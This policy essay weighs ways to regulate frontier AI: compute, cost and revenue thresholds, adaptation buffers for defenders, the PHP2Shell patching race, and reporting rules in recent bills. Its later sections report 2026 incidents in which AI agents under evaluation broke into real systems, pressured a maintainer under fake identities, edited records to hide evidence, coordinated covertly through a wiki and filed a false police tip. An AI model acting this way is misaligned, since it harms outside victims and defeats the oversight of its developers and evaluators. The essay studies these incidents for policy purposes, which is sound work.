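Even the training total has become hard to calculate. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining, 1.5 × 10^25 for later training, and another 10^25 to generate artificial training data with an older model. If the operations used to generate data count, the total is 1.05 × 10^26 and the model is over the threshold. If they don't, the total is 9.5 × 10^25 and the model is under it. Ball and Ramakrishnan list similar questions about failed training runs and about models that keep learning after release. Two states could answer these questions differently, and a developer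 could arrange its work to stay just under the threshold.

In early 2025, Caputo saw increasing evidence that the era of pretraining was ending, but that now looks too strong because large training runs have continued. Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI of about 30 notable models trained with more than 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A threshold meant for a handful of models would then cover hundreds. Appenzeller calls any fixed threshold "a time bomb" because the chips used for AI became about a thousand times faster in ten years.

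SB 1047's $100 million training-cost threshold would have exempted cheaper models, but a fixed dollar threshold also becomes outdated. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) expects any given capability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. On that estimate, a model that costs $500 million to train this year would be matched next year by one that costs $50 million, which the law would not cover even though it may be just as dangerous. A fixed compute threshold has the opposite problem, because it gradually covers models that are no longer remarkable.

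Maldonado would define frontier models by their capabilities instead and have a federal body update the definition. This is closer to the law's purpose, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that it would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, because finding one would bring them under the law. Test results also arrive too late for duties that should apply during training, such as securing the model's weights. A workable compromise would use computing power as a simple first screen, then exempt developers whose models turn out to have unremarkable capabilities. Similarly, the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, but lets the developer argue otherwise.

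### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the companies at the frontier instead of trying to define which models are dangerous. Their sample text applies to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the past year, or plans to in the current one. US law already regulates many banks and insurers this way, because their products change quickly and a failure in a company's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky.

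The approach also covers dangers that don't come from any single model. A company might guard a valuable training method badly, fail to vet an employee who sabotages its security, or run hundreds of small models together as one powerful system. Nobody has to decide when an update counts as a new model, because the company could report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities it has found, and promptly on any decision likely to add one. The proposal leaves open how strict these duties should be, from simple disclosure to something like the supervision of nuclear plants.

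a16z also prefers to look at the company when lawmakers insist on a threshold, but it would use revenue. Appenzeller reasons that a company with $500 million in sales usually has lawyers already, although one that he knows of reached that annual rate in about 15 months with only tens of employees. The choice of measure matters, as four invented companies show. Assume that the two laboratories both exceed 10^26 operations.

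| Company | Cost of largest model | Annual revenue | Annual AI research spending | SB 1047 | Revenue over $500 million | Research over $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established laboratory | $400 million | $10 billion | $8 billion | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| New laboratory with no product yet | $150 million | $0 | $1.2 billion | Covered | Exempt | Covered |
| Fast-growing maker of a coding tool | $20 million | $600 million | $200 million | Exempt | Covered | Exempt |
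| Small, efficient developer | $20 million | $5 million | $60 million | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

A revenue threshold would miss a new laboratory that may be training a very powerful model and catch a toolmaker that probably isn't. A threshold based on research spending would handle both cases better. A company could try to stay under it by dividing its spending among subsidiaries, but courts have long experience of treating subsidiaries as one company, and the attempt would be obvious because there are so few firms at the frontier.

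Ball's own proposal does more to avoid burdening small firms because it is voluntary. Government-authorised private bodies would certify developers that meet a high standard of care, and certification would protect those developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. A startup could stay out and remain under ordinary negligence law, but so could a large, careless developer that thought the protection wasn't worth the trouble.

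Regulating the company therefore answers the objection about startups and much of the objection about obsolete thresholds, but it does little to solve the problem of open weights. A covered company that publishes a model's weights still cannot monitor the copies or stop people from removing the safeguards, and Ball admits in a footnote that how to resolve this is "unclear". In 2025 he thought the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed their marginal risks, but he thought later models could change this.

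Every one of these lines also exempts the small, efficient developer in the last row, whose model would be just as dangerous as the new laboratory's if it could do the same things. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer for a world in which many developers behind the frontier can build highly dangerous models. They write that strict controls on who may possess such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' cooperation. They think that world would amply justify a massive investment in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, which many opponents of SB 1047 also favour.

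## Defending society as AI capabilities spread

Once one developer has trained a model with a dangerous ability, the cost for other developers to match it usually falls each year. Restricting the first model may therefore only delay attackers, so society will need to invest in defences that still work once attackers have the ability too. This is the best argument for acting downstream of developers because, unlike the comparison with hammers, it accepts that a model can be dangerous.

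### How fast a capability gets cheaper

Suppose the first model able to help a novice shut down a power grid costs $100 million to train. A criminal group with $100,000 could train its own version once the cost falls by a factor of 1,000. If the cost falls threefold every year, that takes log 1,000 ÷ log 3, or about 6.3 years. If it falls tenfold every year, that takes three years.

| Years after the first model | Cost if it falls threefold a year | Cost if it falls tenfold a year |
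|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $33 million | $10 million |
| 2 | $11 million | $1 million |
| 3 | $3.7 million | $100,000 |
| 6 | $137,000 | $100 |

The rates are only illustrative, but close to some real estimates. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites OpenAI's GPT-3, which cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of the price, so the price fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year. Ball's more recent estimate, that a given capability becomes about ten times cheaper within roughly a year, matches the faster column.

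Most attackers will never train a model, however, because they can download one as soon as somebody publishes the weights of one that is good enough. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. This is a rough estimate, and it counts models that people can use over the internet as well as open-weight ones. But if it is even approximately right, the table greatly overstates how long restricting one company's model would keep the ability away from attackers.

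### Toner's adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, draws a policy from these trends in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed nonproliferation, a strategy of keeping a dangerous capability out of most people's hands. They wanted governments to track advanced chips, developers to lock down the weights of models that terrorists could misuse, and models to have safeguards against helping with attacks.

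Toner agrees with them that AI could make terrible attacks much easier and that society is not ready. She objects to trying to restrict access indefinitely, and she distinguishes two kinds of target to explain why. A frontier target is whatever the most advanced models can do at the time. A government can follow progress at the frontier by watching a few companies, because the largest training runs always need enormous computing clusters. A fixed-capability target is a particular level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make smallpox in a garage. More people can reach that level every year, so a government would have to watch more and more of them.

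Toner illustrates this with an imaginary history of nuclear weapons in which a bomb needs less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could control bomb-making by watching large enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Real bombs have not become easier to make in this way, but she thinks an AI capability that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

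Her distinction helps explain why SB 1047's $100 million threshold would have become less effective over time. Preventing mass-casualty attacks is a fixed-capability target, but the threshold covered only models near the frontier. The bill could still have provided early warning, because the first dangerous model would have come from a developer with a duty to test it.

Early warning is central to Toner's alternative. She uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available. During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. For example, operators of power grids and water systems could rework their security, and software companies could build the newest models into defensive products before attackers get equally capable ones.

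Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to forecast dangerous capabilities sooner, partly by testing how much models help people with weapons work. The other is to delay the spread of those capabilities, and she approves of the current practice of keeping frontier models private for months or years before anyone releases an open equivalent.

Suppose hospitals need 18 months to replace their most vulnerable systems, and open models catch up with the frontier in nine. Attackers then have nine months to exploit the systems that haven't been replaced. If tests of earlier models give hospitals four months' warning, and developers hold back open versions for another five, the hospitals finish in time. Both the warning and the delay depend on developers, so although Toner argues against nonproliferation, her plan needs some of the testing and restraint that supporters of regulating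 models want.

She acknowledges that the plan could fail. A new technique might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. Reforming the security of critical infrastructure might be extremely hard. If several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil, she would not "particularly like our chances".

Toner also says that her argument doesn't apply to AI systems escaping human control and taking over. People have long experience of adapting to powerful tools in the wrong hands, but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves. Anyone who cites her work to oppose all regulation of frontier models is therefore applying it to a danger she deliberately left out.

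### What adaptation consists of

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already developed a framework for this kind of preparation. They define adaptation, a concept they borrow from climate policy, as reducing the expected harm from a capability while taking its spread as given. In their account, harm from AI has five stages: a capability's development, its spread, its dangerous use, the initial harm and the further damage that follows. Rules for developers act on the first two stages, and adaptation on the other three.

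Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. In the case of a cyberattack on a power grid, avoidance makes an attempt less likely, for instance through international agreements to prosecute cyberterrorists. Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, for instance by using AI to find and repair flaws in the grid's software. Remedy limits the damage from a successful attack, and could include backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid. Criminal penalties count as avoidance, so the proposal to rely on existing law is one part of adaptation, and not the strongest part where attackers are hard to catch.

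The effects of these measures multiply. If 100 attacks are attempted each year, 20 percent succeed and each success costs $5 million, the annual loss is $100 million. If avoidance halves the number of attempts, defence halves the success rate and remedy halves the cost of each success, five attacks succeed at $2.5 million each, and the annual loss falls to $12.5 million. Even if better AI then quadrupled the number of attempts, the loss would be $50 million, half the original amount.

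This result is attractive for ordinary cybercrime, where society can absorb some successful attacks and learn from them. It is less comforting for an engineered pandemic, because cutting the chance of a million deaths to an eighth of what it was still leaves a risk that most people would spend a lot to reduce further.

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which a society identifies risks, plans responses, carries them out and checks whether they worked. They define resilience as the capacity to keep doing this. The cycle can be slow, and they note that measures to reduce smoking took decades to introduce even after its harms were widely known. They also want developers to test models before deployment, report the risks, and release frontier systems in stages so that society has time to adapt. They present adaptation as a complement to restrictions on models.

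### Kapoor and Narayanan on extraordinary intervention

Kapoor and Narayanan go further in favouring resilience over restrictions. Their 2026 essay answers the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is abnormal enough to justify "extraordinary" government action, including limits on what companies may release. Thompson did not define "extraordinary", so they offer three criteria. An intervention is more extraordinary if it is precautionary, meaning that it restricts people because of harms that have not yet occurred, if it limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or if it bypasses normal government, for example through an emergency declaration. They treat these criteria as matters of degree, and think an intervention needs a stronger justification the more of them it meets.

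By this definition, SB 1047 was moderately extraordinary. It was precautionary and put duties on developers rather than attackers, but it went through the normal legislative process. The export controls that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were more extraordinary because the executive branch imposed them on its own authority.

The definition also covers some of the measures that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend. They want better screening of orders for synthetic biology products. A legal requirement to screen would be precautionary, and it would burden companies that sell DNA, which are no more responsible for a bioterrorist's attack than an AI developer is. The requirement may well be good, because it is cheap and targets a step the attacker can hardly avoid. But that argument is based on costs and benefits, and rules for AI developers should be judged the same way.

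The essay's historical argument is stronger. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and teenagers brought down leading shopping sites and search engines. Software companies responded by improving their browsers and operating systems, issuing fixes faster, and paying people who reported flaws. Governments did not restrict computers in response. Automated programs that search for flaws have been "superhuman" for years, as Kapoor and Narayanan put it, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because defenders had deeper access to the systems they were testing.

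The comparison with language models is incomplete, however, because finding a flaw is only part of an attack, and the older tools do little to turn a flaw into a working break-in. Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect a smooth transition. They say schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk, and concede that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run.

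They also concede that government policy on resilience has been "underwhelming". They attribute this to the need for many bodies to act together. Legislators have to provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and somebody has to pass warnings on to thousands of hospitals and town councils. They think the US federal government is bad at this, and that restrictions on a few AI companies look tempting because the executive can impose them alone.

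That explains the neglect, but it also weakens their case. A policy that depends on many agencies governing competently may be better in principle and still fail in practice. They answer that nonproliferation could fail suddenly, since one discovery that made training much cheaper would leave a society with no other defences badly exposed. This is a good reason to pay for resilience now, but not to give up the delay that restrictions can provide while that work is unfinished.

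### Defences in software and biology

The programming language PHP is a useful example of these defences in practice, because up to 70 percent of websites depend on it and hardly anyone is paid to maintain it. According to The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025), Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency commissioned an audit of PHP's source code, which the security company Quarkslab carried out over two months in 2024. The budget was too small to cover all the code, so the auditors concentrated on the most critical parts.

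In May 2026 The PHP Foundation (2026) announced a new security team, funded by a grant from Alpha-Omega, a programme that supports open-source security work. But Reuters' *PHP foundation 'under-funded' with one full-time staff member, director says* (2026) reported that the foundation had only one full-time member of staff that October.

Larger sums have come from AI companies and governments. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using its models, OpenAI has a grant programme for cybersecurity, and two US government research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, have invested in protecting infrastructure from attackers who use AI to find flaws. Credits pay for finding flaws, but a volunteer who maintains a program still has to check each report and write the fix.

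Biological defences are harder to speed up than software defences. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines in a day, while a new vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. Toner's examples of defences include universal flu vaccines, antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, stockpiles of protective equipment and better monitoring for outbreaks, though she stresses that she is not an expert. These would be worth having even if AI never helped a terrorist, because all of them would also help against natural pandemics.

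DNA screening is the measure aimed most directly at attackers, and its history shows how easily such work can stall. President Biden's executive order on AI led to screening rules for buyers with federal research funding, but not for those spending private money. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and that May he told officials to revise or replace the rules.

Better models may also make screening less effective. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 was already useful for obtaining materials unnoticed, which is the step that screening is supposed to block. Defences like screening therefore have to be tested against the newest models, preferably by people who get access before attackers do.

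### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave defenders that kind of access on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it offered the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, describes this as "differential access", giving defenders a capability before attackers can get it. Project Glasswing is close to a deliberate attempt to create one of Toner's buffers.

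Sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating the danger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence and assessed Mythos's skill at finding flaws separately from its skill at writing exploits for them.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit development, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in scores since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics thought the two models were equal because they were looking at results for an earlier version of Mythos Preview or at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

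Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute supported this assessment. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found the biggest improvement in simulated attacks with many steps. In one of these, the model took over the whole practice network in three of ten attempts, and no other model had done so even once.

The evidence on discovering flaws was less clear. Epoch AI found that in April, 21 organisations recorded 142 percent more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 average, and in May 262 percent more. Palo Alto Networks, which makes security products, said that frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in less than three weeks. But these organisations were also spending far more on looking for flaws, so an older model might have found many of the same ones with the same budget.

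The program curl, which moves data between computers, was a harder test because its maintainers had already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. A startup called AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview.

Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws were serious. Both matter a lot to defenders, who have limited time to read reports. But the clearest jump was in writing exploits, which is more useful to attackers. That jump is a reason to give defenders a head start, and exploit writing is also where the comparison with older search tools is weakest.

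The head start was short. Anthropic released Fable 5 nine weeks after it announced Mythos Preview, though the classifiers limited unrestricted use of the hacking ability to vetted organisations for longer. But Anthropic's decision did not bind its competitors, and if they merely continued on the earlier trend, one of them would have matched Mythos Preview's exploit skills by about November.

### The race to repair PHP

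The events of October 2026 were a more demanding test because real attackers took part. In Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them*, the engineer Mihail Kirov explains that he reported two problems in the relevant part of PHP during the 2024 audit, while working for Quarkslab, and filed one as a crash. The flaws looked too hard to exploit, so nobody fixed them. Two years later, three teams independently turned the same defect into a working attack within six weeks. Examining PHP took much less effort by then, although PHP itself had not changed.

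One of those teams was the security company Calif. *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) describes how Calif's researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in early August to find a way to take over machines running PHP. They told the PHP Foundation, and a small group worked in secret on a repair for about ten weeks. The repair changed around 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code. The group also arranged for the largest web hosts to get it before the public release on 21 October, so that attackers could not study it while most websites were still exposed.

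The flaws stayed secret almost until the repair was released. On 20 October their reference numbers appeared on internet forums, and Calif mistakenly published a video of its own attack. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, and mass activity began soon after the release. OpenAI said that frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did, according to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026). This seems to be true of August, but attackers had been at work for four days by the time the public could install the repair.

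The damage was nevertheless much smaller than many people had feared. More than 22 million exposed systems were potentially vulnerable, yet nobody had found a compromised WordPress site by 30 October (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*). Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, gives much of the credit to the secret distribution of repairs, but also thinks defenders were lucky that the flaws were difficult to exploit. By December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was asking whether the security industry had overreacted. The small number of victims doesn't settle that question, because a successful defence would also have kept the number small.

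Some attacks succeeded. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Dream attributes to a Chinese group. The attacker began with a list of about 19,000 firewalls connected to the internet, narrowed it to 240 in four countries, and broke into 24, mostly on 23 and 24 October, two or three days after the repair became public. The attacker concentrated on two that appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government, and probably gained lasting access to its internal network.

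According to Arghire, Palo Alto Networks made the firewalls that attackers took over using the PHP flaws. The company was one of the defenders with early access to Mythos Preview, but testing its own products with a powerful model had not protected it from a flaw in a component maintained by others.

### Whether defence can replace restraint

Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start only because Anthropic tested its model, recognised the danger and gave up sales while other organisations repaired their software. No law required any of this, and a developer in more of a hurry could have released the model to everyone on the first day. Attackers would then have had access to it at the same time as defenders such as Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks.

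The PHP case is better evidence for Kapoor and Narayanan. The researchers who found the flaws kept quiet, the maintainers wrote a fix, and web hosts installed it. This would have protected websites from an attacker using any model or none. Dream also found signs that its attacker had used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi and had installed Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic can close an account if it notices an attack, but no American rule on releasing models could take back open weights that a Chinese company has already published.

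Defenders in the same case needed about ten weeks to repair two known flaws, longer than the nine weeks between Mythos Preview and Fable 5. Three teams had needed only six weeks to turn the defect into an attack, so the maintainers were lucky that hostile groups didn't start sooner. If a model that could find and exploit such flaws had been available to everyone before the repair was ready, far more attackers might have struck first. Delaying general access by a few months can therefore matter a great deal, even when a delay of years is impossible.

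Extra time matters only if somebody uses it. An auditor had reported problems in this part of PHP two years earlier, when they were still very hard to exploit, but the project lacked the money and staff to act on every report it received. More restraint by AI developers would not have fixed that shortage. Paying maintainers might have, as might requiring companies that build products on PHP to contribute to its upkeep.

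A law designed around adaptation buffers would require frontier developers to test for dangerous capabilities, warn the organisations most at risk, and give them early access for a limited time before wide release. Kapoor and Narayanan consider voluntary testing before release a fairly mild intervention that could give defenders more time. Making testing compulsory would regulate models, but with a much more modest aim than keeping a capability out of circulation permanently. The law's benefits would depend on public funding for defenders, since most schools and hospitals could do little with early access on their own.

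## Harm that occurs before a model reaches customers

Giving defenders early access to a model helps only if the danger starts when the developer releases it. In the summer of 2026, AI models attacked real websites and companies while developers or outside evaluators were still training or testing them. Most of these models were running without the safeguards of public products, and nobody had asked them to attack outsiders. These attacks are a problem for the argument for regulating uses instead of models, because a rule on uses depends on there being a user who chooses to do something harmful.

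### The Medicare data portal

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. This one was an internal version without the usual safeguards, and its task was to research medical spending. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), a timeline drawn from documents tabled in the Australian parliament, describes how the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body before it hacked the Medicare site and retrieved both public and non-public data.

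Australian Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the breach's impact "relatively minor" because the data were aggregated statistics, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records, deleted anything or kept its access.

The Australian government heard nothing about the breach for 83 days. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a public tip-off address at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff there read the email the next day, but it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had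 taken far too long.

The only possible user in this case is OpenAI, which had given the agent a lawful research task. Computer crime laws generally apply to people who intend to get into a system and know they have no permission, and nothing published so far suggests that anyone at OpenAI had that intent and knowledge. A negligence claim needs damage, and there was hardly any. Australia's rules on notifying data breaches protect personal information, which the agent apparently never reached. Marles said a taskforce would examine whether the breach was illegal and whether current law was fit for purpose.

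In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), one recommendation was to consider mandatory, time-limited reporting of AI safety incidents, including "misaligned behaviour". The review also raised options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Under British and Australian bribery laws, a company already commits this type of offence if someone acting for it pays a bribe and the company lacked adequate procedures to stop it. A similar offence for AI agents could cover break-ins like this one, which no human intended.

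EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations create no duty to report AI breaches and set no start date, although The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) treats the duty as settled. The Australian government plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and legislation is expected in 2027.

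### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating internally broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and said it suspected an AI agent. According to a letter from Rep. Casar's office, OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that the agent was its own. The office asked in the letter whether OpenAI had been negligent.

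Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. A month earlier, another team had seen agents reach the internet without permission. A second letter from Rep. Casar's office dates the first such breach to 26 May and mentions another alert on 5 July, after which the evaluations again continued.

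A rule on how customers may use AI would have been irrelevant here. A rule for developers might have helped if it had required OpenAI to suspend a test as soon as an agent got onto the internet without permission. By late June the company had enough information to follow such a rule, though its staff would still have had to recognise what that information meant.

### The UK government's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident between 25 and 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

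In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the test system on 28 July and shut down every run within an hour.

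AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters to measure what the models could do at their best. It had not told them to leave real people alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules. OpenAI similarly found in its own investigation that its agents behaved worst when they had a great deal of time and computing power for a task that might be impossible, according to Fortune (2026). But the faulty instructions do not fully explain AISI's results, since an agent also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

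This time the user was a government laboratory, so the case doesn't clearly support either side of the argument. Laws against computer misuse and fraud cover this kind of conduct, but again no person intended it. Rules on developers would not have controlled AISI's internet settings, unless those rules required developers to check an evaluator's precautions before giving it an unfiltered model. AISI itself adopted the most direct remedies: tighter network controls, monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checks that each task can be solved in the intended way.

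### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that some of its models, including Mythos 5, had gained unauthorised access to real systems during pre-release tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which left the test environment connected to the internet. The company later searched far more of its records. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the models' instructions described the test as a simulation with no internet access. One model attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

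The models had been told that nothing was real, but this may not excuse their behaviour. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 still attacked. The company called the behaviour misaligned but narrow in scope, and unlikely in ordinary use. It also noted that in these incidents Claude had never tried to hide evidence or coordinate with other agents. That reassurance applies only to the incidents Anthropic had examined, because in AISI's test the same model hid evidence and tried to coordinate.

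On 9 October Anthropic published a further report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, describing actions that Claude had taken on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, but Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

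Anthropic was again the user, or shared that role with the partner that had built the tests. Giving the police false information is usually a crime only if the person knows it is false, and no person knew about this tip. A developer rule like SB 1047 would probably not have led to the tip's disclosure either, because a false tip is far less serious than a mass-casualty event. A reporting duty as broad as the one Australia is considering might have led to disclosure, but only after Anthropic had noticed the tip.

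### The developer as user

Supporters of use rules can fairly reply that even in these cases someone is running the model, usually its developer. A legislature could require anyone who runs an AI agent to take reasonable care that it does not break into other people's computers, and the duty would apply equally to OpenAI, AISI and a bank. The rule would need no compute threshold, and it would cover small companies with dangerous agents, even though most proposed model rules would exempt those companies.

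Existing law offers some recourse in the meantime. Two weeks after OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging Face breach, a group of state attorneys general wrote to the company about preserving its records. Their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) covers any earlier incident in which an OpenAI model entered a computer system without authorisation. If an intrusion did serious damage, the victim could sue, and a jury would probably want to know why an evaluation had continued after two alerts.

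The harm so far has also been small, and testing is meant to produce some of these discoveries. Companies have responded to them though no statute required them to. For instance, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

If the developer counts as a user, however, regulating uses gives it duties covering training, testing and internal work before any customer is involved. Those duties are most of what opponents of SB 1047 wanted to avoid. They could be simpler than the bill's and apply to more companies, but developers would still not be free to build models as they liked.

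It also leaves regulators dependent on the developer for information. A bank's customer can complain about a fraudulent letter, but the victim of an internal agent may never notice the harm. Hugging Face detected its intruder itself, while Services Australia learned of its intruder from OpenAI. In another case, outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had been using a German wiki as a message board. When moderators deleted the pages, one agent told the others where to find a backup. The agents stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site, which the researchers took as a sign that employees had found out and shut them down. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had apparently decided not to disclose the incident.

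The small amount of harm is only partly reassuring. AISI judged that in several of its cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on a person being alert rather than on a technical barrier. In all of the 2026 incidents, people could still stop the agents once they understood what was happening. AI researchers use "loss of control" for the more serious case in which people cannot stop a model, perhaps because it has copied itself onto other computers or disabled the systems that monitor it. A penalty for the developer would then come too late to be of much use, and Toner excluded this danger from her argument for adaptation.

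### How recent bills treat internal use

Two weeks before the Medicare breach, a bipartisan group led by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill would override state laws on AI development for three years, Roll Call (2026) reported. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The plan would have to cover decisions about internal deployment as well as release, so a company could not wait until it had a product to sell before assessing the risks.

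The draft would also require developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft's definition, unlike those in state laws, does not require actual harm. This matters for internal incidents because many of them have been near misses.

Obernolte later sponsored a more demanding bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Large developers would have to assess a model's risks and then decide whether to use it internally. Every three months, they would normally send the Commerce Department a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use. They would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. Such incidents include loss of control, and a model deceiving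 its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

These deadlines would have made a modest difference in the Medicare case. OpenAI knew of the breach by 12 August. A 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 15 August, 26 days before the company emailed Services Australia. A deadline of 15 days from discovery would have required one by 27 August, two weeks before the email. Neither would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach, which made up most of the delay.

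The bill might not have required a report of the breach anyway. It defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, and the Medicare breach was far below both thresholds. The breach would have had to qualify as a loss of control, a term missing from the bill's list of definitions. Any report would also have gone to officials in Washington, who would then have had to tell Australia.

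The bill would do more to reduce dependence on the developer. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside organisation with access to their records, staff and systems. It would assess how they handle risks, including those from internal use, and report to the government at least every six months. The assessor could ask why an evaluation had continued after an alert, or how often agents had reached the internet without permission. Casar asked OpenAI the second question in August and had not received a count when he wrote again.

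Most of these incidents happened during tests, which complicates the case for such laws, because a legal duty to test for dangerous abilities would mean more tests of this kind. SB 1047 exempted such tests from the risk assessment it required before internal use. A better law would set rules for the tests, such as barring internet access unless the tester can justify it and requiring that someone have the authority to stop a run.

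### Stolen weights

Theft of a model's weights is another danger that does not involve customers, and the developer's classifiers and monitoring do not work on a stolen copy. The theft is already a crime, but the most likely thieves of frontier models include foreign governments, which courts are unlikely to punish.

A developer that considered only its own losses would spend too little to protect its model's weights. It already has a commercial reason to protect them, since they are expensive to produce. But if someone stole a copy, the developer could keep selling access, so it might lose much less than the public would if the thief used the model to attack hospitals.

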